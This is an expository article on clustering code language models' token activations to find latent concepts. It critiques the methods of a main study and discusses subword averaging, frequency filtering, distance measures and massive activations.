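# Clustering the activations of code language models to find latent concepts, and testing the clusters

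## Code models, their activations and the idea of a latent concept

A code language model is a neural network that learns from source code to predict or represent the pieces of a program. Such models complete a half-written line, find a function from an English description, or flag a likely error. The network turns each piece of a program into a list of numbers, called activations, that reflects both the piece and the code around it. Some researchers study what these lists represent by grouping similar ones, without specifying in advance what the groups should be. When one group contains comparison operators and another contains mathematical functions, they interpret the groups as latent concepts that the network has learned. This interpretation needs further testing. Much of the method comes from earlier work on English text.

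### From a line of code to an activation

Take one line of Java:

`if (count < limit) return count;`

A token is a unit of code such as a name, an operator or a bracket, and this line has nine of them, from `if` to the closing semicolon. A model may split a token, such as a long name, into two or more subwords. A parser, the program that reads code according to the grammar of its language, arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree. The top of this line's tree is an if statement. One branch holds the condition, a comparison of `count` with `limit`, and another holds the return statement, with the second `count` under it. The two occurrences of `count` are spelled the same but have different places in the tree. The parser can use a token's place to give it a grammatical category, called its syntax tag. *UniXcoder* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a short Python function,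 where the branch above the name `data` marks it as a parameter.

A language model usually receives only the row of tokens, not the tree. The models in this field are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. An activation is the vector that a given layer produces for one token in its context. CodeBERT, a code model from 2020, has 12 layers, according to *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a paper on tagging programming questions. The `<` in the line above therefore has 12 activations in CodeBERT, one per layer.

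Context comes in through a step called attention, which Guo and colleagues write as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V are three transformations of the vectors from the layer below, and d is the number of entries in each transformed vector. The product QKᵀ scores how much each token bears on each other token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each token's result is a weighted average of the rows of V. The mask M contains 0 where a token may draw on another and minus infinity where it may not, which makes the weight zero. In an encoder all entries of M are 0, so every token draws on the whole input. In a decoder a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. An encoder's activation for `<` can therefore reflect `limit`, while a decoder's can reflect only `if (count <` and the code above that line.

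### One character, three jobs

In `count < limit`, the character `<` compares two numbers. In the Java declaration `List<String> names`, it opens the argument of a generic type, which is a type that takes another type as its parameter. Here the argument restricts the list to strings. In PHP, a language for web pages, `<` is the first character of the opening tag `<?php`, which marks where program code begins. These three uses share only their spelling. If a model treats `<` as its own token, all three enter the network as the same vector, apart from position, so any other difference between their activations has to come from context. This raises the question of whether a model's activations distinguish the three uses.

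*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025), the main study on code, opens with the example of the token `<`. Attribution methods score each input token by its influence on a prediction. Such a method may mark `<` as important without showing which of its roles mattered. The study therefore looks up the cluster that contains that occurrence of `<`. A cluster is a group of token activations that an algorithm puts together because they lie close to one another. The study reports a cluster that groups `<` with `==` and `!=`, and another case in which `<` is grouped with PHP opening tags.

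These cases show that the uses can separate, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how often they do. The PHP case also comes from a CodeBERT model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise programming languages, and an opening tag is almost enough to identify the language. CodeBERT's earlier training data probably contained few such tags, because Feng, Guo and colleagues (*CodeBERT*, 2020) trained it on individual functions, and a PHP opening tag normally appears at the top of a file, outside any function.

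The separation may also fail because an activation reflects both a token's spelling and its role, which are hard to distinguish. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses subtraction to isolate the role of Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B. He averages the response of each neuron (a single unit that outputs one number) over prompts in which a token plays its role, such as `for` in a loop. He then subtracts the average over prompts in which the same token appears in a string, in a comment or in another grammatical role, with a matching mix of surrounding constructs. The remainder reflects the role. Clustering groups whole activations without this subtraction, so if the spelling outweighs the role, all three kinds of `<` may land in one cluster even though the model encodes the difference somewhere in the vector. A merged cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model fails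 to distinguish the three.

### Clustering against probing

The more established way to study activations is to train a probing classifier, a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from them. For `<`, researchers would collect many examples, label each as a comparison, generic type or PHP tag, train the classifier on the activations of some, and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the uses. *ConceptCoder* (2026) applies a linear probing classifier to models such as Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 to identify which predefined code concepts are present.

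Probing "tests one hypothesis at a time" (Wilam, 2026, *What, Where, and How*), so researchers must list the properties to test in advance and will miss any that nobody thought of. Sharma and colleagues add that the syntax of code is so regular and repetitive that a probe can score well without the model having formed any abstraction. Some results support this objection. Wilam's probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B distinguished a Python construct from its bare keyword elsewhere with between 97.6 and 99.7 per cent accuracy at every one of the model's 28 layers. Scores that high from the lowest layer upward are little evidence of where, or whether, the model builds anything more abstract.

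A probe can also rely on surface cues. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed five general language models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3, for eleven roles that a variable can play, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. The probes averaged 0.90 on a scale where an uninformative score gives 0.50. For the role of keeping the best value, the probes reached 0.95, but a simple classifier that saw only the characters of the code reached 0.90. The researchers then edited the code to remove the role. The probes usually scored the original above the edited version, but at their fixed thresholds they still assigned the role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited examples.

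Clustering has the advantage of not needing a list of properties chosen in advance. The algorithm receives activations without labels and groups them by how the vectors are arranged. K-Means, for example, assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. If asked for 350 clusters, it will divide almost any large set of vectors into 350 clusters, even random vectors, so the existence of a cluster proves nothing about the model. Researchers must then show that the group means something, which is easier with probing. Vasson and colleagues had stated the property in advance, so they could build edits that ought to change the result. A researcher with an unlabelled cluster must first propose an interpretation to test.

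Like clustering, a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Several features can be active for one token, whereas K-Means puts each activation in exactly one cluster. A `<` that is an operator, part of a loop condition and next to a short variable name therefore goes only into the cluster it most resembles.

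### The origin of the method in work on BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) developed the procedure for English in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They ran news sentences through it, collected an activation for each word at each layer, and clustered each layer's activations separately. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every point alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups to form a tree. They argued against pre-defined concepts because a fixed list gives a narrow view of what the model has learned, and choosing the list introduces the bias of the people who make it.

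They define a concept loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", in the sense that some linguistic relation connects the words. Names of ice-hockey teams form a semantic concept, words that occur in a certain position of the sentence form a syntactic one, first-person singular verbs form a morphological one, and words that begin with "anti" form a lexical one. A cluster is only a candidate until a human annotator finds a linguistic meaning in it, which makes it a latent concept.

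Hardly anyone would have thought to look for some of the concepts they found. One cluster put words for female relatives, such as "Moms" and "Granny", together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not say whether the people in those jobs were women. Two neighbouring clusters contained similar-looking decimal numbers, one for percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other for sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Ordinary part-of-speech tagging would have labelled all of them cardinal numbers. Like the `<` example in code, this split follows meaning in context rather than form. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives a similar case, in which the word "trump" falls into several clusters that capture different facets of it.

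Dalvi and colleagues call a cluster uninterpretable when annotators see no relation among its words, though they note that BERT may still have learned a relation there that people cannot comprehend. The caution is fair, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because people cannot tell whether a cluster nobody can name is an unfamiliar concept or an accident of the algorithm. It is therefore safer to treat "latent concept" as a hypothesis that the cluster reflects something the model has learned, until other kinds of tests support it.

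### The main study on code

Sharma and colleagues apply the method to source code and call it Code Concept Analysis. They aim to describe the model as a whole without relying on hand-made categories, and to use that description to make explanations of single predictions easier to understand. They take activations from each layer, cluster them with K-Means, and label the clusters, partly with a parser and partly with human annotators and a large language model. They fine-tune the models on particular tasks and edit the input code to see how the clusters change. Finally, they link the tokens that influenced a prediction to the clusters those tokens fall in.

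The researchers sort their findings into three levels. A lexical cluster contains `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, variable names that end in the same digit. A syntactic cluster contains the access modifiers `public`, `private` and `protected`, which control what other code may use a class or method. A semantic cluster contains the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. The levels overlap, because the names in the lexical cluster also share a grammatical role, and so do the mathematical functions, since a program calls each of them in the same way. The semantic cluster is interesting because it excludes all other function names, which would have been included if the grouping were based on grammar alone. These are selected examples, and judging how typical they are requires measurements across all clusters.

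The study covers three models, which differ in design and in size:

- CodeBERT is an encoder with 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Feng and colleagues trained it on code and English descriptions in six languages, Java and PHP among them. It learned to restore hidden tokens and to detect tokens that another program had swapped in.
- UniXcoder, from 2022, can run as an encoder or as a decoder, depending on a prefix in the input. Guo and colleagues included flattened syntax trees in its training, so a cluster in UniXcoder that follows the grammar may owe something to trees the model has seen.
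- DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from June 2024, is a decoder with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, trained it to predict the next token and to fill gaps in the middle of a file. Sharma and colleagues used the version with additional training to follow instructions.

All three models are small and older than the coding models in use in 2026. A larger version of the Lite model, with 236 billion parameters, already existed in 2024. Most of the detailed results come from CodeBERT, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the Lite model. The findings from these clusters can't be assumed to hold for current systems without a new study.

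As of October 2026 there appears to be no published study that clusters the token activations of a newer code model. The closest is Wilam's *What, Where, and How*, which studies Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the first-generation DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam finds the neurons that respond in every varied prompt containing the construct, removes those that also respond to the bare keyword, and clusters the resulting sets of neurons by overlap. In one layer of the Qwen model, nine Rust keywords and names connected with types and traits (Rust's way of declaring shared behaviour) formed a tight group, with an average overlap of 0.535, against 0.112 for random groups of the same size. Of three other groups, two were marginal and one was no tighter than chance. The DeepSeek model showed no such type-and-trait group. Random groups are a lenient comparison, because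 the clustering had suggested which groups to test. Wilam also listed the constructs beforehand, so the method could reveal an unexpected relation among them, as it did, but could not have discovered a group such as `abs`, `max` and `floor` among unsorted tokens.

Researchers have continued to develop the method for language models in general. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), for example, replaces the clustering step with a learned codebook of K reference vectors. A trained encoder maps each activation to the nearest reference vector, and the tokens that share a reference vector make up a concept.

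### Four questions about a cluster

Suppose an algorithm returns a cluster that contains `<`, `>`, `==` and `!=`. To check whether it matches a known syntactic category, we can tag its tokens with a parser and count how many share the same tag. Even a perfect match may be uninteresting, since a cluster of only semicolons would achieve one. A cluster that matches no tag may be the kind of discovery that clustering is meant to make possible.

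One way to test a cluster is to see whether people can name the concept it represents. Annotators, or a language model in their place, look at the cluster's tokens with the surrounding code and propose a description. Their success depends both on the cluster and on how readily they find a pattern in any list of words.

A researcher can check whether a cluster reappears by running the algorithm again from another starting point, or by renaming the variables in the code and clustering the new activations. A cluster that does not reappear is a poor candidate for something the model has learned, though one that does may only reflect regularities in the code sample.

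Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, because information can be present without any detectable effect on the output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Wilam found that for constructs with fewer than about twenty neurons of their own, switching those neurons off had no measurable effect on the predicted token, although probes, which read the whole activation, still recognised the constructs with more than 97 per cent accuracy. The `break` statement had 362 neurons of its own, and switching them off did less specific damage than switching off a random set of equal size. To show that a model relies on a cluster of comparison operators, a researcher would likewise have to change the activations and check whether the predictions change.

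## Collecting activations from a body of code

Every test of a cluster starts from a table with one row for each token in a sample of code and one column for each dimension of the activation. To build this table, researchers choose programs, parse them into tokens, run the model on them, take the output of one layer and combine each token's subword vectors into one vector. They then usually discard the most frequent tokens. These choices limit which clusters any algorithm can find.

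### Choosing the programs

Sharma and colleagues took their code from Project CodeNet, a collection of 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 programming exercises and contest problems on AIZU and AtCoder, two websites that judge solutions automatically (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021, *CodeNet*). Each submission is a single file that reads test input and prints a result, and most contain only one function. The collection also records each submission's language, whether the website accepted it and, if not, what went wrong.

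Sharma and colleagues also tried CodeSyntax, a smaller dataset of 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions. Shen, Chen and colleagues built it for *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) to test whether models connect tokens that belong together in the syntax tree, and they left out any code that CodeBERT had seen in training. Sharma and colleagues found that the unfamiliar library calls and inconsistent names in CodeSyntax obscured the effects of editing the code. It also lacked the records they needed for fine-tuning, which CodeNet has. CodeNet's language field provides the labels for a language-recognition task, and its judges' reports of compile errors provide those for an error-detection task.

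These are sensible reasons for a controlled experiment, but they favour code that is easy to study. CodeSyntax draws on open-source projects, where irregular names and unfamiliar library calls are normal. Puri and colleagues warn that CodeNet's solutions are at high-school and early college level, may have few comments, and do not suit people looking for business software interfaces or advanced design patterns. Contest solutions also rarely need databases, logging or code spread over several files. They do need arithmetic, so a cluster of `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` is unsurprising. Sharma and colleagues also report a semantic cluster that contains `logger.error`, which would be unusual in contest code and may come from their runs on CodeSyntax.

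Contest code is also repetitive. Sharma and colleagues drew their fine-tuning data from 200 to 500 problems. If the clustering sample had the same make-up, 4,000 programs would include 8 to 20 solutions to each problem. People who solve the same problem often take variable names from its description, so tokens may cluster because they come from the same problem. Puri and colleagues identified near-duplicate submissions and excluded them from their ready-made benchmark sets. Sharma and colleagues do not mention a similar step.

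### Parsing the code and running the model

Tree-sitter, a parser for many programming languages, divides each program into tokens and gives each token a syntax tag. It also works on code that does not compile, which matters because the judges accepted only 53.6 per cent of CodeNet's submissions. Researchers parse first because the model's subwords often do not match the parser's tokens, and each tag must correspond to one vector.

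Sharma and colleagues extracted the activations with NeuroX, a Python toolkit for analysing neural networks. NeuroX treats anything between two spaces as one word, so `count<limit` would be a single word unless the researcher first puts spaces around the `<`. Rewriting code this way can remove line breaks and indentation, which mark where a block begins and ends in Python. Sharma and colleagues do not say whether they kept this layout. Keeping it could affect the result, since Shen and colleagues found that including tokens such as newlines and semicolons noticeably changed how well models picked out syntactic relations in code.

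The parser also limits what can enter the table. Students at Iowa State University built a library called cocoa for the laboratory behind the main study. It removes OpenMP directives, which are instructions for running parts of a program in parallel, because Tree-sitter cannot parse them, so we cannot use the library's clusters to learn how a model represents those directives.

Once the tokens are ready, the model processes the code. Here the difference between an encoder and a decoder becomes important. Compare the beginnings of two Java declarations:

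`int total = 0;`

`int total(int[] a) {`

`total` names a variable in the first line and a method in the second. An encoder such as CodeBERT can use the `=` or the `(` that follows, so its two activations for `total` can differ. A decoder such as DeepSeek-Coder can use only `int total` and the code above it. If that earlier code is the same, the two activations are identical at every layer, and no clustering algorithm can separate them. The activations can first differ at the next token. A decoder cluster that mixes variables with methods is therefore poor evidence that the model fails to distinguish the two.

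Decoders can also produce misleadingly tight clusters. Many Java contest solutions open with `import java.util.*;`. When several programs start with the same tokens, a decoder gives those tokens the same activations in every program, and they form a perfectly tight cluster that reflects only the shared opening. In an encoder, later code also affects these activations, so they differ between programs. Sharma and colleagues do not state whether they ran UniXcoder as an encoder or a decoder.

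The length of each input matters too, even for an encoder. In CodeSyntax, Shen and colleagues counted 12 types of syntactic relation in which the two related tokens are more than 10 tokens apart on average. For some types the average exceeds 100. No type averaged more than 10 in their English and German text. Giving a model whole functions instead of single lines lets it use much of this context.

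### Choosing a layer

Researchers often cluster the embedding layer as well as the numbered layers. The embedding layer comes before the first attention step, so its vectors contain no information about the surrounding tokens. Its clusters can therefore reflect little except a token's spelling and the general meaning the model has learned for it.

BERT only roughly follows the usual expectation that early layers represent spelling, middle layers grammar, and late layers meaning in context. Dalvi and colleagues found that clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer and became less common in later layers. Clusters based on suffixes peaked in the lower-middle layers, perhaps because an ending such as "ful" carries grammatical information. Clusters matched parts of speech best in the middle and higher layers. However, words with related meanings, such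 as terms for family members, already grouped together in the lower layers, and clusters based on capital letters became more common towards the top. For code, Sharma and colleagues also report less grouping by spelling in deeper layers, but they find the closest match to syntax in the early and middle layers.

Activations in the last layers also depend on what the model learned to do. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) found in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* that fine-tuning BERT to tag parts of speech greatly increased the number of clusters in its upper layers that matched parts of speech. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so its last activation for `total` may reflect the expected `=` or `(` as much as the name itself. A middle layer may be better for studying how a model represents the current token.

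The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 12 is the last in CodeBERT but less than halfway up DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 27 layers. Sharma and colleagues measured spelling patterns at layer 12 in both, so they compared CodeBERT's last layer with a middle layer of DeepSeek-Coder. Their main syntax figures for DeepSeek-Coder come from layer 27, so the spelling and syntax results for that model also come from different depths.

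### Joining subwords into one vector

Suppose a model splits the identifier `rowTotals` into `row`, `Total` and `s`. The chosen layer produces three vectors, but the parser has one tag for the whole name. Dalvi and colleagues solved the equivalent problem in English by averaging:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m

Here h₁ to hₘ are the vectors of the m subwords, and v is the vector for the whole token. The table shows this calculation for `rowTotals` and a second name, `colTotals`, with two numbers per vector instead of the hundreds in a real model. For simplicity, subwords shared by the two names have the same vectors in both.

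| Token | First subword | Second subword | Third subword | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rowTotals` | `row` (2, 0) | `Total` (4, 3) | `s` (0, 6) | (2, 3) |
| `colTotals` | `col` (2, 3) | `Total` (4, 3) | `s` (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

The averages are 1 apart. The distance would be 3 if the researcher had kept only the first subword of each name, and 0 if they had kept only the last, making the two names indistinguishable. Averaging brings names that share subwords closer together, and keeping only the last subword does the same for names that share an ending.

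The method of joining subword vectors affects how we should interpret lexical clusters such as the one with `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. If CodeBERT splits each name before the digit, the vector for `1` makes up half of the average, or the whole result if only the last subword is used. The cluster could then reflect the joining method as much as any concept of numbered variables in the model.

NeuroX can keep the first subword, the last, or the average of them all, and it keeps the last by default. Sharma and colleagues do not say which they used, so a repetition of their study should try both averaging and the default. The better choice may depend on the model. In an encoder, every subword can draw on the complete name, but in a decoder only the last one can. The decoder's vector for `row` cannot draw on `Totals`, which comes later, so averaging mixes in activations for an unfinished name.

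If the model's tokenizer drops a token, for example because of an unusual character, NeuroX fills that token's row with zeros. These identical rows will form a meaningless cluster unless the researcher removes them.

### Removing frequent tokens

A few tokens occur very often in code. K-Means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, and every occurrence of a token counts in that total, so a token that occurs 15,000 times has as much weight as 1,500 tokens that occur ten times each. Sharma and colleagues found that common tokens such as `int`, `{` and `;` dominated the clusters and produced large, uninformative groups. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* also reports that K-Means often yields clusters dominated by frequent tokens.

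Sharma and colleagues removed every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, which left about 310,000 tokens. After clustering, they also discarded any cluster with more than 15,000 members. With 350 clusters, the average size is just under 900, so this second rule removes only clusters at least about 17 times the average size. They do not report how many clusters they discarded, and they still give their results as counts out of 350.

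Dalvi and colleagues filtered English much more severely, mainly because their clustering algorithm needs so much memory. They started with about 5 million tokens from 250,000 news sentences. They removed words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). About 210,000 tokens remained, or 4 per cent. Their clusters thus describe how BERT represents fairly rare words. Of the 174 labels their annotators produced, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. The filter may explain part of that imbalance, since it removed grammatical words.

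Hawasly and colleagues tested how filtering words by frequency affects the results. They clustered activations from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and compared the clusters with English parts of speech. They then removed every word that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. They measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95 per cent of the words carry the same tag, and coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matches.

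| Data | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 27.5% | 55.6% |
| Filtered by frequency | 22.2% | 28.9% |

Coverage fell by almost half, and the percentages are consistent with a drop from 25 to 13 of 45 tags. Some of this loss is almost automatic, because a few very common words make up most occurrences of certain English tags, such as the determiner tag. Once those words are gone, no cluster can match those tags.

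The filter also halved the amount of data, which may have lowered both scores by itself. When Hawasly and colleagues increased the data from 245,000 to 906,000 words in a separate experiment on a fine-tuned BERT model, alignment rose from 60.2 to 68.3 per cent and coverage from 60.0 to 75.5 per cent. Comparing the filtered data with a random half of the full data would have isolated the effect of frequency, but they report no such comparison. Their filter also removed rare words, which Sharma and colleagues kept. The test is a good reason to suspect that filtering loses structure, but it cannot show how much structure the 15,000 limit loses in code.

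Removing the most common tokens could lose more information in code than in English, because in code these tokens have several grammatical roles. In Java, `{` can open a class, a method, a loop or a list of array values. A `(` can begin a list of arguments, group part of a calculation or enclose a type conversion. The word `int` can give the type of a variable, a parameter or a method's result. Once these tokens are removed, clustering can't show whether the model distinguishes their uses, which is the same kind of question as the one about `<`. The model still receives the tokens as context for others, because the filter removes only their activations, after the model has run.

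On the other hand, filtering removes some easy successes, such as a cluster of only semicolons. A compromise would be to keep a random sample of perhaps 1,000 occurrences of each common token. This would limit the weight of `{` while still letting its different uses form separate clusters. Sharma and colleagues do not report a run with this kind of sampling or one without the filter.

### The size of the sample

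Sharma and colleagues describe their sample size in three ways. In the main text, they say they randomly selected 30,000 code snippets from CodeNet. In the appendix on computing resources, they say they ran all experiments on about 4,000 snippets. Elsewhere in the appendix, they list the main datasets for extracting activations as having 4,000 lines of code each.

The number of tokens left after filtering suggests that the sample was most likely about 4,000 programs. If 310,000 is the number of token occurrences, 30,000 snippets would have contributed about 10 each, which is very few for a complete program. With 4,000 programs, the average is about 78, which is plausible for short contest solutions. That is far too many for an ordinary line of code, but a file that stores each program on a single line would explain the description of the sample as 4,000 lines. Sharma and colleagues mention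 much larger exploratory runs, and the figure of 30,000 may come from one of those.

The difference matters because the frequency limit is an absolute number, 15,000 occurrences. To pass it, a token must occur almost four times per program on average in a sample of 4,000 programs, but only once in every two programs in a sample of 30,000. A researcher who followed the main text would remove many more kinds of token and could obtain different clusters from the same model. The programming language of the sample is also uncertain. The instructions for labelling the clusters refer to Java tokens, but a random sample from all of CodeNet would be mostly C++, which CodeBERT's code training did not include.

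Anyone repeating the study should therefore run it on about 4,000 Java programs and then on 30,000, setting the frequency limit as a share of all tokens so that it has the same effect in both runs. Publishing the list of removed tokens would show readers which parts of the language the clusters cannot describe.

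## Choosing a distance measure and a clustering algorithm

A clustering algorithm groups tokens whose activations lie close together, so its clusters depend on how the researcher measures closeness. Studies in this field mostly use one of two measures. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between two activations u and v, one for each of their d dimensions:

‖u − v‖² = (u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²

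Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Doubling every entry of u usually changes its Euclidean distance from v but never its cosine distance. If all vectors have length one, squared Euclidean distance is twice cosine distance, so the two measures give every token the same nearest neighbours.

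### How one large dimension can decide the result

Suppose three tokens have the activations A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1) and C = (6, 1, 0). A differs from B only in the last two dimensions and from C only in the first. The table shows which token is nearer to A, before and after dividing the first dimension by 10.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 | 16 | B |
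| The same, first dimension divided by 10 | 2 | 0.16 | C |
| Cosine similarity | 0.990 | 0.998 | C |
| The same, first dimension divided by 10 | 0.500 | 0.970 | C |

Dividing by 10 only changes the unit, yet it changes A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance from B to C. C is the nearest by cosine similarity both before and after the division, but the margin before it is only 0.008 because the first dimension contributes nearly all of both scores.

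Suppose the first dimension mostly reflects a token's position in the file and the other two mostly reflect its grammatical role. An algorithm that uses unscaled Euclidean distance would put A with B and so group these tokens by position. A researcher who saw only the clusters might conclude that the model ignores grammar.

### Large dimensions in transformer activations

Activations of real language models do have dimensions like this. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 (an early decoder) and the older model ELMo. The average would be about 0 if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh describes the activations as occupying a narrow cone.

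Such high averages can't arise by chance, because the cosine similarity of two random vectors with 768 dimensions, the number in BERT and GPT-2, typically differs from 0 by only about 0.04. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that transformers trained on several kinds of data have average similarities far outside the range for random vectors. A raw similarity is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. If pairs of random tokens have an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of `count` with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

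Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. In layer 11 of BERT, a single dimension accounted for 88 per cent of the average similarity. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a text model whose architecture Feng and colleagues reused for CodeBERT, two dimensions accounted for 92 per cent.

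A dimension with large values determines which tokens are nearest neighbours only if those values vary widely from token to token. If they are nearly constant, the dimension raises all cosine similarities together and cancels out of Euclidean distances. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the most variable dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original Euclidean distances. In layer 9 of GPT-2, after they removed three of the 768 dimensions, the new distances explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in the originals. BERT was much less affected. After they removed one dimension, the figure stayed above 92 per cent in every layer up to 9 and in layer 12, though it fell to 43 per cent in layer 11. Their Euclidean values for RoBERTa, CodeBERT's closest relative, are identical to their cosine results at every layer, which suggests a copying error and leaves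 no usable Euclidean figure for that model.

These dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. The first tokens of many programs might form a cluster for the same reason.

Large dimensions can also reverse a finding about layers. In the upper layers of GPT-2, different uses of the same word seemed hardly more alike than random words, as if those layers no longer encoded the word's identity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions, uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer. Sharma and colleagues' finding that code tokens cluster less by spelling in deeper layers could have a similar cause. Clustering the same layers again after rescaling the dimensions would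 test this.

Later decoders contain even larger values, known as massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size. In a vector with 2,048 dimensions whose other entries are all about the median size, one value 1,000 times the median makes up 99.8 per cent of the squared length. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the layers with very large values, one or two directions held 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of directions to reach the same share. Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model, belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so anyone who clusters its activations should check for very large values first.

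*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on only a few tokens. Their values barely change from one input to another, but other tokens lack them, so the affected tokens lie extremely far from the rest. K-Means may then use some of its clusters for these few tokens and have fewer left for everything else. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the values grow to several hundred times their previous size at one layer and then carry over into later layers. Clusters could therefore change abruptly between two neighbouring layers even if the model's treatment of grammar or meaning did not. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single dimension, the same one for every input to a given model, controls whether a token develops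 these values.

The model depends on massive activations, but their exact values seem to matter little. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that setting them to zero severely damaged the model, while replacing them with their averages did no significant harm. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of the text models GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no influence on the predicted words. A distance dominated by such dimensions mostly measures variation that has little effect on the model's predictions.

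Most of this evidence comes from models of ordinary text, and none of the figures above is for a code model. In describing their clustering, Sharma and colleagues mention no rescaling and give no figures for single dimensions. Before clustering a layer, a researcher can check whether a few dimensions dominate the distances by listing the largest shares of the total variance, since a dimension's share of the variance equals its share of the average squared distance between tokens.

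### Centring, standardising and whitening

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. It leaves the distance between any two tokens unchanged, so it has no effect on a method that uses Euclidean distance. It does change cosine similarity, because the vectors are now measured from the average instead of from zero. When the example's tokens are centred on their own average, A has a similarity of 0.58 with B and −0.87 with C, so B is now the closer match by cosine. Centring removed the first dimension's common offset but not its large variation. It also removes whatever all tokens in the sample share, which in a Java-only sample includes anything that marks the code as Java.

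Standardising divides each centred dimension by its standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the dimension's mean and σ is its standard deviation. Every dimension then has the same variance. In the example, the squared distance becomes 9 between A and B and 4.5 between A and C, so A is closer to C than to B.

However, standardising also weakens dimensions that vary widely because they separate different kinds of token. Suppose there are 768 dimensions of random noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and in one of them the model also places names at −3 and operators at +3. That separation adds 36 to the average squared distance between a name and an operator. After standardising, it adds only 3.6, while the noise in the other dimensions counts as much as before.

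Standardising also works poorly when there are massive activations. If 999 tokens have values near 1 in some dimension and one token has 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32. Dividing by it nearly erases the differences among the 999, and the outlier is still about 32 standard deviations from the average. Leaving the few affected tokens out of the clustering may work better.

Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions. It rotates the centred data so that its axes follow the main directions of variation, called principal components, and then divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has equal variance. Whitening magnifies the weakest components, which often contain mostly noise, and it requires many more tokens than dimensions. Whitening just A, B and C within the plane they span makes the three pairwise distances equal, which removes every difference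 the researcher wanted to measure. With 310,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the damage would be far smaller, but strong groupings would still affect the distances less than before, because they often create the directions of greatest variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several such corrections on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by comparing similarities between words with human ratings. Standardising worked best and improved on the original activations everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large dimensions vary most. Centring and removing the seven strongest principal components was generally effective but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

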